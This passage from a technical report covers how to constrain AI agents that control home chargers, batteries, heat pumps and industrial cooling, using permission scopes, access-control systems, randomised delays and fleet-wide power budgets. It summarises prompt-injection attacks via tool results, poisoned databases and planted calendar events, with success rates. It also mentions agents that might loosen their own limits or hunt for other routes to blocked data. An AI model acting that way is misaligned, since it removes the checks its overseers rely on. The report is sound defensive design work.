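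In two other simulations, whoever sets the price or reward coordinates consumption. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026), a learning agent offered three households payments to reduce or shift their consumption. On the test day, their combined peak fell from 11.89 to 7.60 kilowatts, with no significant new peak afterwards. *Load Management of Distribution Systems via Online Dynamic Pricing* (2026) used prices that adapted to the load on a local network with electric cars. Over the last 14 days of a four-month simulation, the average daily peak was 25.3% lower than under the reference tariff. The paper assumes that customers respond rationally to prices and leaves late, partial or missing responses for future work.

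All three approaches depend on information about total demand or congestion. An agent that sees only tomorrow's price list lacks this information, however capable it is. Agents that have it may still all move from a busy hour to the same quiet one if they read the same congestion report at the same moment. A randomised delay helps because it separates their actions even when their reasoning is identical.

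Updates to a shared model are harder to judge. European operators know when the hour changes and can prepare for it, but a new version of the model could change a whole fleet's behaviour overnight, with no warning to the control room. However, a company can correct its agents' instructions far more quickly than Germany could send technicians to hundreds of thousands of solar installations. It can also test an update before release by running many copies of the agent on the same prices, with realistic differences between the simulated homes, and adding up their consumption minute by minute.

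## Designing the permission scope

A permission scope is the set of devices, actions, value ranges and times for which an agent's credentials are valid. A command outside the scope fails whether the agent misread a request, followed instructions planted in text it read, or reacted to the same price as thousands of other agents. The scope works only if software outside the model checks each command. Telling the agent not to touch the boiler is not enough, because every model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition sometimes obeyed planted instructions.

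The designer first decides which devices the agent may control and which kinds of action it may take, then which values it may set, at what hours and for how long. The designer must also decide whom the agent acts for, whether it may delegate its authority, and who can revoke that authority.

### Devices and kinds of action

A good device list names each device. A category such as "all heaters" grows whenever someone buys a heater, and probably nobody reviews the scope when that happens. Home Assistant is free software that people run at home to control devices from many manufacturers. According to its *Best practices with Assist*, its voice assistant can reach only what the householder selects, and householders should select as little as possible. The page gives speed and cost as its reasons, but a short list also limits damage.

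Four kinds of action should each require a separate permission. Reading gives the agent information, such as a battery's charge. Operating uses a device for its normal purpose, such as starting to charge a car. Changing settings alters how the device behaves from then on. Administering determines who may do any of these things.

Matter, a standard that lets smart home devices from different manufacturers work together, divides authority in nearly the same way. Matter's *Access Control Guide* lists four levels, View, Operate, Manage and Administer, each including the ones below it. According to matter.js' *Proxy View Value*, a documentation page for a Matter software library, Operate covers a device's primary function, Manage adds its lasting configuration, and Administer adds the access list. The device checks each request against that list and refuses it if the sender's level is too low.

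Permission to operate a device can include permission to change its settings. By default, the Operate level is enough to send a device commands and to write its stored values, unless a particular function requires a higher level. A designer therefore has to check what Operate permits on each model of heat pump or charger.

Permission to operate a device can also be too broad. In *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016), Fernandes, Jung and Prakash analysed 499 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform and found that more than 55% had authority they didn't need, because the platform's permissions were too coarse. An app that only had to lock a door could also unlock it. Similarly, an agent that only needs to pause chargers doesn't need permission to start them. This matters when a grid is already short of power, because starting chargers adds load.

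Read access needs limits too. Meter data can reveal when a house is empty, and access to email or calendars exposes the agent to prompt injection.

An agent should not be able to change its own limits. If it can edit its access list, it can remove every other restriction, and the scope then depends on the judgement of the model it was meant to restrain. An agent could loosen its limits without any bad intent. If a householder complains that the car didn't charge, and the agent finds that a limit prevented it, raising the limit looks like a helpful fix. The restriction also has to cover indirect routes, such as changing the settings of the software that checks commands or going through another agent with administrative rights.

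Matter alone cannot enforce an agent's limits if the agent works through a shared controller. The controller that sets up a Matter device automatically receives the Administer level, and the device's access list identifies controllers rather than the people or programs using them. If a householder and an agent both use Home Assistant, the heat pump receives all their commands from the same sender, so Home Assistant has to apply the agent's limits itself.

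### Home Assistant's limited and full access

In May 2024, Home Assistant (2024) introduced an interface that gives language models the same access as its existing voice assistant. A model can use the devices the householder has selected, but it can't perform administrative tasks.

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) rejected this interface as too limited. They wanted agents that could also repair a home system, for example by restoring a failed automation or dealing with an offline device. They instead connected their agents to Home Assistant's general programming interface, which covers devices, automations and connections to manufacturers' systems.

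The researchers also gave the agent a temporary token, a digital key that a user could cancel before it expired. They wrote its tools by hand and gave it no access to the operating system or network configuration. The test home contained dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, but nothing critical. When the researchers asked for information from these closed systems, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, and failed. This was an informal check rather than a security test, but it shows why the limit has to be in software, since the agent kept looking for another way to get the information even with no attacker involved.

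The results make the broader access hard to justify for unattended use. The best score on 25 failure-recovery test cases was 48.6 out of 100, compared with 89.9 on ordinary requests involving several devices. The measure penalizes both missing and unnecessary commands. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez had therefore given the agent broader access for the work it did worst. A repair agent could instead read logs and propose a fix for a person to apply.

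Home Assistant's current defaults are also broad. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes how to connect outside agents such as Claude or ChatGPT through the protocol of that name, a common standard for linking agents to software tools. The "Device control" set of tools covers only selected devices, while the "Home Assistant" set lets an agent read everything and perform any action. A new installation offers every set on its main web address, including those that come with later additions, and requires an administrator's account. A read-only option is off by default and applies only to the main address, so an agent that connects through the separate address for Device control can still switch devices.

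People have practical reasons to accept broad access. In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, Bhutani (2026) describes giving Claude a long-lived token to find clutter and errors in an installation that had grown for years, and was very pleased with the results. In a poll attached to the article, 30% of 396 respondents would give an AI full access to their smart home, while 35% preferred read-only access with safeguards, though readers of such an article are hardly typical householders. homeassistant-ai's *ha-mcp*, which is a popular type of connection software, also favors broad access. It recommends an administrator's token, although other tokens work with limitations.

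Agents are still gaining new capabilities. According to Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), the 2 December 2026 version of Home Assistant lets an AI assistant connect new devices and services and reorganise the home's devices. A householder who approved "all tools" a year ago may have agreed to much less than that setting now allows.

openHAB, a rival system, has more restrictive defaults. It leaves script execution and full access to its programming interface switched off, and it recommends giving the assistant a separate user account with restricted rights. But its standard tools can still create and delete automation rules, so anyone who wants an agent that only operates devices would have to restrict its access further.

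### Values, hours and expiry

A Matter access entry records the level of authority, the authentication method, the senders it applies to and the parts of the device they can reach. It has no field for a value range, permitted hours or an expiry date. Permission to operate a charger therefore covers any power the charger accepts, at any hour, until someone changes the entry.

The designer can limit the agent to a range of values by giving it a narrower tool. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that an exposed script becomes a tool the model can call directly. A household could expose a script called "charge the car by a given time" instead of the charger itself. The script would fix the maximum power and reject impossible deadlines, so the model would choose only the deadline. These limits hold as long as the agent has no permission to edit the script or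 reach the charger another way.

Another approach is to let the device reject an agent's suggestions. Matter 1.6, published in June 2026, added time-limited suggestions for thermostats. According to the Matter Handbook, a thermostat can compare a suggestion with the user's preferences, recent manual changes and current conditions, then report why it didn't follow it. This works well when the agent's suggestions are often right but the device has better information about the room. It works less well for a load controller that has sold a guaranteed reduction in demand, because some thermostats will reject the suggestion.

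Permitted hours should apply to when the device acts. Otherwise, an agent with permission only during the day could send a command at noon that starts a charger at 3 am. The scope should also limit how far ahead the agent can schedule commands, or an agent with permission for one day could schedule a month of them.

An expiry date on a permission makes someone reconsider it. In openHAB's diagnostic tools, for example, an agent's change to the logging level reverts after 30 minutes unless the caller specifies otherwise. The same approach would work for a temporary change to a battery's reserve level.

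Expiring permissions create a risk in a large fleet. Suppose permissions for 40,000 chargers lapse at the same midnight, and each charger returns to its factory setting of charging whenever a car is connected. That alone could add up to 280 megawatts of demand. The scope should therefore specify what each device does when the agent's authority ends, and a company should stagger the expiry times.

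### For whom, through whom and until when

An agent should have its own account. In openHAB, a token carries the rights of the user who created it, and according to a project description on the software directory Glama, Home Assistant's long-lived tokens work the same way. An agent using the householder's token can therefore do whatever the householder can, and the records may not show which of them sent a command. A separate account also lets the household cut off the agent's access without locking out a person.

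The agent's role can also depend on who is giving it orders. According to Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, a page on using Claude as a home's assistant, the broad set of tools works only for administrators and not from voice devices. Excluding voice devices is sensible because anyone in the room can speak to one. In a fleet, the agent could be acting for the customer, the energy supplier or the grid operator. If the customer has asked for a full battery before a storm, the scope should state whether the supplier's instruction to discharge it can override that request.

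Many agents pass parts of a task to other agents. If the scope allows this, the recipient should get only the authority its part of the task needs, and never more than the original agent has. That authority should expire no later than the original permission, and the recipient should not be able to pass it on. Cancelling the original permission should cancel every permission that came from it.

Device standards can widen access in a similar way. Matter 1.6 introduced a shared network that several controllers can administer together, so they can all use the devices without setting them up again. This saves work for a household with two phone brands, but approving another controller could give an agent behind it access to the heat pump, battery and charger at once.

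Someone must be able to revoke the agent's authority without its cooperation. In a home, any adult resident with an account should be able to do this, and the devices should have manual controls. A platform's security staff need the same power across a fleet. Cancelling the agent's access token may not stop existing schedules and automation rules. openHAB can list the rules an assistant created, making them easier to find and delete. Home Assistant's December release shows when someone last used each long-lived token, which helps a household spot tokens it has forgotten.

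Revocation may also arrive late. Matter stores the access list on the device, so a charger that loses its connection to the administrator keeps the old list until the connection returns. Credentials that expire after a few hours reduce this problem if the charger or its controller checks the expiry locally.

### How AC4A and SEAgent enforce permissions

Two research systems from 2026 show how software can check an agent's commands. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource paired with an action. Resources form a tree, like folders on a computer, so permission to read a year's calendar includes every month and day in it.

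AC4A intercepts each tool call the agent makes. The application supplies a function that translates the call and its inputs into the permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds, separately for each kind of action, and allows the call only if no required permissions remain. In a home, for example, the agent might have permission to operate the charger but not to change its settings. AC4A would then allow a command to start charging but block a command to raise the charger's maximum current.

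Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a simple game and on a flight booking that used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. The demonstrations show the mechanism working but include no success rates or tests against attackers.

The translation function is the weak point, as the paper acknowledges. AC4A can't check whether the function describes a call correctly. If a manufacturer applies the label "read" to a command that reschedules a charger, an agent with read access can reschedule the charger. Permissions also last until someone removes them, and removing one may not end the agent's access if a broader permission still covers the same resource.

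AC4A does not support numerical conditions yet, so a purchase limit of 200 dollars, the paper's example, would have to become a separate resource. A heat pump's temperature range would need the same workaround. Because the translation function receives the actual inputs, it could classify 20 degrees as "normal heating" and 28 degrees as "exceptional heating", and the household could permit only normal heating. This would work, but somebody would have to write and maintain that function for every type of device.

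*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that also considers what the agent read before it acted. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which the surrounding system enforces a policy that the agent can't override. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. Other agents and databases have labels too.

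SEAgent records the flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases as a graph. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for a path that matches a rule, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks sensitive actions after an agent has read unfiltered outside material. Another blocks an untrusted agent from using a sensitive tool, even if it persuades a trusted agent to make the call. A check of only the last agent's permissions would allow that call, so SEAgent is directly useful for controlling delegation.

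In tests, attacks that used planted instructions never succeeded against SEAgent. Against an agent with no defence, they succeeded 39.14% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark. On another benchmark, the undefended agent carried out 21.76% of the attacks that aimed at physical harm and were delivered through tool results, and 80% when the instructions came from a poisoned database. Ji and colleagues examined untrusted agents only in a case study because they found no large benchmark for them.

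SEAgent had mixed effects on ordinary tasks. It wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Accuracy rose slightly on tasks that used one tool or at least three, but fell from 79.27% to 71.34% on tasks that used two. In a second test that used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%. The paper calls the overall difference modest, which is fair for the average but understates the loss for someone whose agent mostly uses two tools.

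A zero attack rate also depends on correct labels and a matching rule, because SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. The paper's printed rule against planted instructions misspells the label it tests, writing "integrality" for "integrity". This is probably a typo in the paper, but a similar one in a working policy could disable the protection without anyone noticing. For high-wattage devices, blocking any action the policy doesn't mention is the better default. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent exceeds its authority only when an outsider prompts it, so their tests don't cover mistakes the agent makes on its own.

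Home energy management would soon conflict with SEAgent's rule against unfiltered material, since an agent like the one El Makroum and colleagues tested takes the car's deadline from a calendar. The rule blocks a legitimate charging command if the calendar counts as unfiltered, but if the designer labels the calendar as trusted, the rule no longer protects against malicious calendar events, the route Nassi and colleagues used. A better solution is an ordinary program that reads the calendar and passes only a departure time to the agent. The agent never receives the event's title, so an outsider who adds a false event can affect little more than when the car charges.

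### A written scope for one home

An example home has the devices from the example fleet: a 2-kilowatt heat pump, a 5-kilowatt battery and a 7-kilowatt car charger. Its assistant must keep the house warm and have the car ready each morning at a low cost. The values below are illustrative, and the household would choose its own.

| | Heat pump | Battery | Car charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| May read | Room temperature, power | Charge, power | Connection, car's charge, power |
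| May operate | Set target temperature | Charge, discharge or stop | Start or pause |
| Value range | 18 to 21 °C | 20% to 90% full | Up to 7 kW, car up to 80% full |
| Hours | Any | Any | 9 pm to 7 am |
| When authority ends | Return to household's heating schedule | Stop | Return to household's charging timer |

Together, the three devices may draw no more than 10 kilowatts. The assistant has its own account, which expires after 30 days, and acts only on requests from the adults in the home. It can schedule actions on any of them up to 24 hours ahead but can't create permanent rules or instruct other agents. It also can't update device software, change the limits in the table or add devices to the list. Any adult in the home can end the assistant's authority, which also cancels its scheduled actions.

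Each command should state a final setting rather than a change. A program on the home's hub checks the values, the hours and the combined power before passing on a command. The charger's own access list can't enforce the 10-kilowatt limit on combined power, because the charger doesn't measure what the battery and heat pump are drawing.

The worst results within this scope are unpleasant but bearable. A faulty assistant could let the house cool to 18 degrees, empty most of the battery at a bad time or leave the car uncharged. The home's largest swing falls from 19 kilowatts to 15, because the three devices can draw at most 10 kilowatts and the battery can supply 5. Someone who depends on a medical device or needs the car for emergencies would want a higher minimum charge for the battery or the car, and the hub would have to enforce it even if the assistant did nothing.

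### Changes for an industrial cooling plant

If the agent instead manages cooling at a frozen-food warehouse whose compressors and pumps draw 3 megawatts, that one warehouse can cause as large a swing in demand as 200 of these homes. A wrong setting could also spoil food, damage a compressor or injure someone working on the machinery.

The agent should no longer operate individual machines. It can propose a target temperature within an allowed range, perhaps minus 24 to minus 20 degrees, and the plant's industrial controller selects which compressors to run. The controller also enforces minimum running and resting times, since frequent restarts wear out compressors. Food safety rules and the equipment's specifications determine the range, so the site's engineers set it rather than the agent's user.

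The agent may read alarms but can't silence them, and it has no connection through which it could change the safety systems. When a technician starts work on a machine, a physical lock isolates the machine from every remote command, because an error in a software permission could kill someone.

A 30-day permission is too long for such a plant. The shift supervisor could renew the agent's authority at the start of each shift, after checking which machines are under maintenance. The supervisor can also revoke it with an on-site switch that works without the internet. The controller then continues with its last safe targets, since stopping all the compressors would disrupt refrigeration and suddenly reduce electricity demand.

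Outside companies need separate permissions. A load controller may request a power reduction, such as 1 megawatt for half an hour, but the plant's own system decides whether the stored cold allows it. If the agent relays the request, neither the agent nor the load controller should gain the other's authority over the plant. Changes to the permitted temperatures should need approval from two engineers, because they outlast any single command.

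### When to ask a person

Confirmation is most useful when a decision is rare, its effects are easy to understand and the person has information the software lacks. For example, a householder can judge whether the car can be only half charged tomorrow morning. Adding a device to the scope should also require the person's approval, since it changes what the agent can do for weeks.

Routine adjustments don't need individual approval. An assistant that revises the plan for three devices every 15 minutes would ask for approval 288 times a day, and few people would keep reading the requests. According to Home Assistant's instructions for connecting Claude, Claude asks for permission before calling any tools. This is a reasonable precaution at first, but if it applies to checking the temperature as well as to starting the boiler, the important request looks much like the others.

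The choices offered in a permission request also affect security. SEAgent blocks the requested action unless the user allows it once or chooses to always allow the same pattern. Choosing "always" creates a permanent exception that takes priority over other rules, so one hasty click can override them from then on. In one AC4A mode, a language model works out the missing permissions and proposes them for approval. Another mode grants them automatically, which Sharma and Grossman say offers no security beyond a record of what happened. Neither evaluation measured how carefully people read the requests, so it is still uncertain how much protection confirmation adds.

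Software should compose the approval request from the actual command, for example "Start car charger now, 7 kW, until 80% full". The agent's summary is less reliable, because an attack that makes the agent take a harmful action can also make it hide that action.

A household can review one plan each evening instead of each command, with a warning if the plan differs much from a normal night. A load controller can do the same for a fleet. Before a new rule takes effect, staff should be able to see how many megawatts of load it could move and when, which is more useful than asking them to approve each charger individually.

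### Permitted in each home but harmful in total

Suppose 50,000 homes use the scope in the table and every assistant schedules charging for the same cheap hour, starting at 2 am. Each charger draws 7 kilowatts, within its permitted range and hours, to fulfill a legitimate request. Together, the chargers add 350 megawatts of demand. AC4A would confirm that each assistant had the permission it needed, and SEAgent would detect no suspicious information in any home.

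A widely copied scope can itself cause many devices to act at the same time. If every household accepts 9 pm as the start of the charging period, thousands of plugged-in cars may start charging at once. Germany's solar panels had the same problem because they shared a shutdown frequency.

Tightening each home's permission scope is an inefficient way to limit the fleet's total load. To keep 50,000 chargers within 100 megawatts in the worst case, each could draw no more than 2 kilowatts, even on nights when most of the others are idle. A limit on the fleet's total power would let some cars charge at 7 kilowatts while others wait. Determining whether the waiting cars are on a street with spare transformer capacity would still require checking the state of the local grid.

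## Rate limits, action caps and randomised delays

A fleet needs its own limits because its total load can jump even when every home stays within its permission scope, as when the 50,000 chargers all start at 2 am. Rate limits and randomised delays restrict how fast the load changes, and action caps restrict how much it changes. Like permission scopes, they work whatever the reason for a command. But they also hinder a fleet when the grid needs it to respond within seconds, so they need exceptions, and a loosely written exception can undo the protection.

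### What each limit bounds

A limit on commands per minute is easy to add, since many web services already have one to protect their servers. But it restricts the number of messages, which may have little to do with the amount of power they control. If a load controller's software can address a whole group, one "start charging" command sent to 40,000 chargers can add up to 280 megawatts of load. An agent that starts the same chargers in 400 batches of 100 sends 400 commands and may hit the limit. The limit can therefore block a gradual increase in load while allowing a sudden one. It is still worth having because it catches an agent stuck in a loop.

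A limit on megawatts changed per minute is more useful, because it gives automatic reserves and the control room time to respond. On its own, though, it doesn't cap the total change. At 10 megawatts a minute, an agent could move the example fleet through its largest swing, 600 megawatts, in an hour.

An action cap is meant to limit the total change an agent makes to a fleet's power consumption. The weaker version limits only the size of each command, so an agent can exceed the intended total, even unintentionally, by sending more commands. The stronger version limits the total load that the agent's commands are currently holding above or below the fleet's planned consumption, regardless of when it sent them.

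The plan also needs checking. If it includes a 300-megawatt step at midnight, an agent that follows it exactly has changed nothing by this measure, but the grid still receives the step.

A limit on how many times each device can switch protects compressors and relays from wear. It also stops an agent from repeatedly turning the same devices on and off, a pattern that kept grid frequency swinging in the Swedish simulations. However, it doesn't stop all the devices from switching together the first time.

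All of these limits are safer if the software adds up the sizes of increases and decreases instead of letting them cancel out. If an agent raises consumption by 50 megawatts in one city and lowers it by 50 in another, the software would then count 100 megawatts. The net change is zero, but power lines can still overload, as in Soltan and colleagues' simulation of the Polish grid. A separate limit for each area where the network has little spare capacity also reduces the risk.

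### A power budget that refills

A power budget combines a rate limit with a small allowance for sudden changes. Computer networks have long used the same method, known as a token bucket, to control traffic. The budget refills steadily until it reaches a maximum:

budget now = the smaller of (maximum budget) and (budget left after the last command + refill rate × minutes since then)

The software allows a command only if the change it would cause is no larger than the budget, and then subtracts that change. Over any period, the agent can therefore change at most:

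largest change = maximum budget + refill rate × length of the period

If the budget's maximum is 20 megawatts and it refills at 5 megawatts a minute, an agent that has been idle can change 20 megawatts at once and no more than 70 megawatts over ten minutes. With a separate cap of 100 megawatts on the total change in effect, the agent reaches the cap after 16 minutes at the earliest. Without that cap, it could change the example fleet's full 600 megawatts in a little under two hours. These values are illustrative, and a company would set its own by comparing them with the largest loss its grid operator prepares for and with the limits of the local network.

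Increases and decreases in consumption should both use up the budget. If decreases restored it, an agent could switch the same batteries back and forth all day without exhausting it. But correcting a mistake also uses budget. An agent that has wrongly started 20 megawatts of heaters can stop the first 5 megawatts after one minute, but needs four minutes to stop them all. That delay is usually tolerable, because an abrupt correction would disturb the grid a second time.

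The software also has to count each command against the power budget before the devices respond. Counting the full rated power of every device addressed is cautious, but it can waste most of the budget because many of the chargers will have no car connected. Counting the power the devices can actually deliver is more efficient but relies on recent readings, and an agent's information about its devices may be wrong. A company could start with rated power and switch to measured figures only for groups of devices whose reports have proved reliable.

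A command such as "pause until 7 pm" changes the load twice, once when the devices stop and again when they restart. If the software counts only the first change against the budget, 60 megawatts of heat pumps may come back on at 7 pm uncounted. The software therefore has to reserve part of the budget for each scheduled change, in the minute when the devices will act. It has to do the same for the expiry of temporary settings and permissions.

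A cap can also be too low for the fleet to finish its work. Suppose the 50,000 cars from the earlier example may together draw no more than 100 megawatts between 9 pm and 7 am. If each car needs two hours at 7 kilowatts, the fleet needs 700 megawatt-hours, which takes seven hours at the cap. If each needs three hours, the fleet needs 1,050 megawatt-hours, which takes ten and a half hours, so some cars won't be ready by 7 am. A company should do this calculation before it sets the cap, because it will be tempted to remove the cap if customers complain.

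### Britain's charge-point rule

Britain already requires a randomised delay in home and workplace chargers. Under Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes the charging rate. It picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The charger must also support random delays of up to 1,800 seconds and let the default maximum be changed remotely.

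The owner can cancel the delay each time. The delay also doesn't apply if another user has overridden it, if an equivalent random delay has already been applied to the same change, or if the charger is providing "response DSR services" (DSR, or demand-side response, means changing consumption to help the grid). *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* also require the charger to refuse an override that could endanger someone.

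The UK's charge point rules cover private charge points sold for use in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, according to *Regulations*, a government guidance page for sellers. The rules exclude public and rapid charge points, so a company with thousands of public chargers can't count on a built-in randomised delay.

BEIS, then the energy ministry, wanted the rule because it was worried that many chargers might start or stop at once, for example after a price drop (BEIS impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, 2021). It rejected a voluntary scheme because it expected one to give too little protection.

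The same regulations require most chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm. Owners can change the hours, but if many chargers keep a default that begins at 10 pm, they will all be ready to start at that moment. This makes the random delay more important, because it spreads out their starts.

The UK government's consultation document *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (December 2025) reports that some companies had read the exception for owners as permission to let users switch off the delay permanently. The government had meant the exception to apply to one charging session at a time, such as when a driver needs to leave soon.

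The consultation draft of the UK government's *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026) would revoke and replace the 2021 rules, extending the randomised delay to home batteries and most electric heating.

| | 2021 rules | Draft replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Private charge points | Private charge points, smart home batteries, smart electric heating up to 45 kW |
| Default random delay | Up to 600 seconds | Up to 10 minutes |
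| Required capability | Up to 1,800 seconds | Up to 30 minutes |
| Remote adjustment | Yes, without saying by whom | Yes, by a load controller |
| Cancelling by the user | Each time | Each time, and the delay returns at the next use |
| Other exceptions | Equivalent delay already applied; response DSR services | Services that a load controller directly controls |

The 2021 rules appear to still be in force as of December 2026. The draft's delay rule would take effect for charge points six months after ministers make the regulations, and for batteries and heating on 31 December 2027. In August 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) still described the appliance regulations as forthcoming. Charger sellers may want to check whether that has changed.

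The last row of the table matters most for AI agents. The draft defines a load controller broadly, as anyone other than the user who creates or changes a control signal or controls its timing. It also counts any change in when or how fast electricity flows as a flexibility service. The UK government says the delay will not apply when a device is responding to a load controller's instructions. An ordinary overnight charging schedule from a load controller's agent would seem to escape the delay, although such an agent can reach far more chargers than any household. The government plans to use licences to require load controllers to protect grid stability instead. Until those duties apply, the company has to build equivalent protection into its own software.

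A household's assistant that uses the householder's account may be able to cancel the randomised delay at every charging session. If told to charge the car as soon as power is cheap, it might well do so to follow that instruction. The agent should not have permission to cancel the delay or change its length.

Power cuts also synchronise devices. The consultation proposes that when power returns, appliances should resume after a random delay unless someone switches them on by hand. Appliances under a load controller would also cancel their old schedules and wait for new instructions. If communications fail but the power stays on, devices would carry on as before, which avoids a sudden change in load. The government proposes to publish these measures as voluntary good practice first and make them binding from 2029.

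### What a random delay does to 700 megawatts

If 100,000 chargers at 7 kilowatts start in the same second, demand rises by 700 megawatts in one step. With a uniform random delay, in which every length up to the maximum is equally likely, the average rate of increase is:

average rate = (number of devices × power of each device) ÷ maximum delay

| Maximum delay | Average increase | Added in the first 30 seconds | Total increase |
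|---|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate step | 700 MW | 700 MW |
| 600 seconds | 70 MW a minute | 35 MW | 700 MW |
| 1,800 seconds | About 23 MW a minute | About 12 MW | 700 MW |

The rise is also very even, because independent random delays largely average out across so many chargers. With the ten-minute delay, about 10,000 chargers start each minute, and that number typically varies by only about 100, or 0.7 megawatts. This requires the delays to be independent. If a faulty update made every charger pick the same "random" delay, they would all start together. A manufacturer can test for this by restarting a batch of chargers at once and comparing their delays.

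The delay leaves the total at 700 megawatts. It gives power stations and batteries time to adjust but doesn't add supply, and it may do very little for a local network. On the street with 40 chargers from the first section, the load still reaches 280 kilowatts within ten minutes. If that overloads the transformer, the delay has only postponed the overload. A cap on how many chargers run at once would prevent it.

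A fixed delay also gives less protection as the fleet grows. With a million chargers, demand would rise by 700 megawatts a minute with a ten-minute delay and by about 233 with a thirty-minute delay. Germany's solar shutdown setting had the same weakness, though companies can lengthen the British delay remotely. But limiting the increase from even 100,000 chargers to 20 megawatts a minute would require a 35-minute delay, which is longer than the rules require chargers to support.

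Randomised delays are a small inconvenience to users. Under the default, the average wait is five minutes, and the longest means a 7-kilowatt charger delivers just under 1.2 kilowatt-hours less, which hardly matters overnight. The delay matters more to someone who plugs in a car, sees nothing happen and assumes the charger is broken. BEAMA, a trade body for electrical manufacturers, wants the government to keep the delays to a minimum. The consumer charity Citizens Advice asks for transparency about how delays and overrides work in practice. That seems the better answer to most complaints, since a message such as "charging starts in four minutes" explains the wait without weakening the protection for the grid.

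### Why separate caps add up

Suppose a company runs 20 agents, one for each region, and lets each change the load by at most 40 megawatts. Together they could change it by 800 megawatts without any agent exceeding its cap. If they share a model and use the same forecast, they may well do so at the same moment.

The company could divide a safe total equally, so that 20 agents sharing 100 megawatts would get 5 each. This is wasteful, because an agent that needs more than 5 can't draw on the others' unused shares. With a shared budget, each agent must reserve part of the 100 megawatts in a single software ledger before it sends a command. One agent may use 40 megawatts if the others need little, and when nothing is left, agents that need more must wait.

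The ledger has to handle requests one at a time. Otherwise two agents could both read that 40 megawatts remain and both take them. Reservations should expire so that a crashed agent doesn't hold its share forever, but not before its devices have returned to their planned consumption. The company also has to decide what agents may do when they can't reach the ledger. If each may still change consumption by 2 megawatts, the 20 agents can change it by 40 megawatts in total, which keeps the company within its limit as long as the ledger always leaves 40 megawatts unallocated. Letting the agents fall back to their old individual caps would again allow a combined change of 800 megawatts.

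A shared budget can also be divided unfairly. An agent that reserves as much as it can at the start of every hour will leave too little for the others, perhaps including the one that handles requests from the grid operator. Setting aside part of the budget for those requests is a simple precaution.

Limits also add up across companies. Five load controllers that each stay within 200 megawatts can together move 1,000, and none of them can see the others' commands. Only a grid operator or a regulator can set a limit across all of them. In August 2026, Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero decided to leave specific technical requirements to the bodies that maintain the grid codes, the technical rules for everyone connected to the network. So a national limit on megawatts per minute would have to come from those bodies.

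### Where to enforce the limits

Each point between the agent and the switch has a different view of the fleet.

| Place | What it can see | Limits that suit it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Its own power and switching | Random delay, switchings per hour, maximum power | Doesn't know what other devices are doing |
| Home hub | One home's devices | The home's combined power | Misses commands that go straight from the vendor cloud to a device |
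| Vendor cloud | One manufacturer's devices | Megawatts per minute across the brand | Misses other brands |
| Load controller | Its customers' devices, often of several brands | Shared budget for all its agents | Misses other companies' commands to the same devices |

A limit built into the device is the hardest to bypass by accident. It still works if the internet connection fails, and it applies to every command, whichever company sent it. However, a software update can remove the limit, so an agent that can release updates effectively controls it. A device also can't enforce a limit on the whole fleet, because a charger following its own rules can't detect that 100,000 others are about to start.

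The load controller and the vendor cloud can total the megawatts being switched across the fleet, but a single fault or intrusion in either can remove the limit for the whole fleet. Like the permission checks, the software that enforces the limit should run outside the agent, under credentials the agent doesn't hold. The vendor cloud should have its own limit even when every load controller has one, because it may be the only place that commands from several load controllers all pass through.

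The best arrangement puts controls in more than one of these places. The device applies the random delay and counts how often it switches, the hub limits the home's combined power, and the load controller and vendor cloud each keep a budget in megawatts. The limits don't need to match, since the strictest applicable limit takes effect.

A load controller can also pass a cap down to the devices. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero distinguishes instructions, which tell an appliance exactly what to do, from constraints, such as keeping demand below 5 kilowatts between 5 and 7 pm. The worst case under a constraint is easy to calculate. If 40,000 chargers each have a limit of 3 kilowatts, they can't draw more than 120 megawatts together, even if the agent then crashes. When the constraint ends, however, all the chargers may return to full power at once unless they apply a random delay.

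### Operator-set bounds in AI-run cooling

A well-known industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. Google's AI company DeepMind first built a system that recommended settings to the plant's operators, and in 2018 it described a version that applied the settings automatically. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had little confidence.

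Software in the cloud then checked each chosen action against limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checked it again against its own limits. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary automatic rules. DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings for safety. It still reported average energy savings of around 30%, up from about 12% when the system started.

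A team from DeepMind and Google later tested learned control at two commercial sites with the building equipment company Trane. In 2022 the team reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%, and said that keeping within the sites' constraints was one of the main difficulties. The trials show that learned controllers can save energy within firm limits set by others, although DeepMind reported the figures itself and there were few sites.

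The limits in these cooling systems protected servers and cooling equipment. An agent could stay within a safe temperature range at 50 sites and still start their chillers in the same minute. A company that runs several plants needs a power budget across all of them as well as the engineers' limits at each site. The systems also used specialised models that chose among numerical settings, so their record is weak evidence of how a language model with access to a wide range of tools would behave.

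### Keeping room for fast grid services

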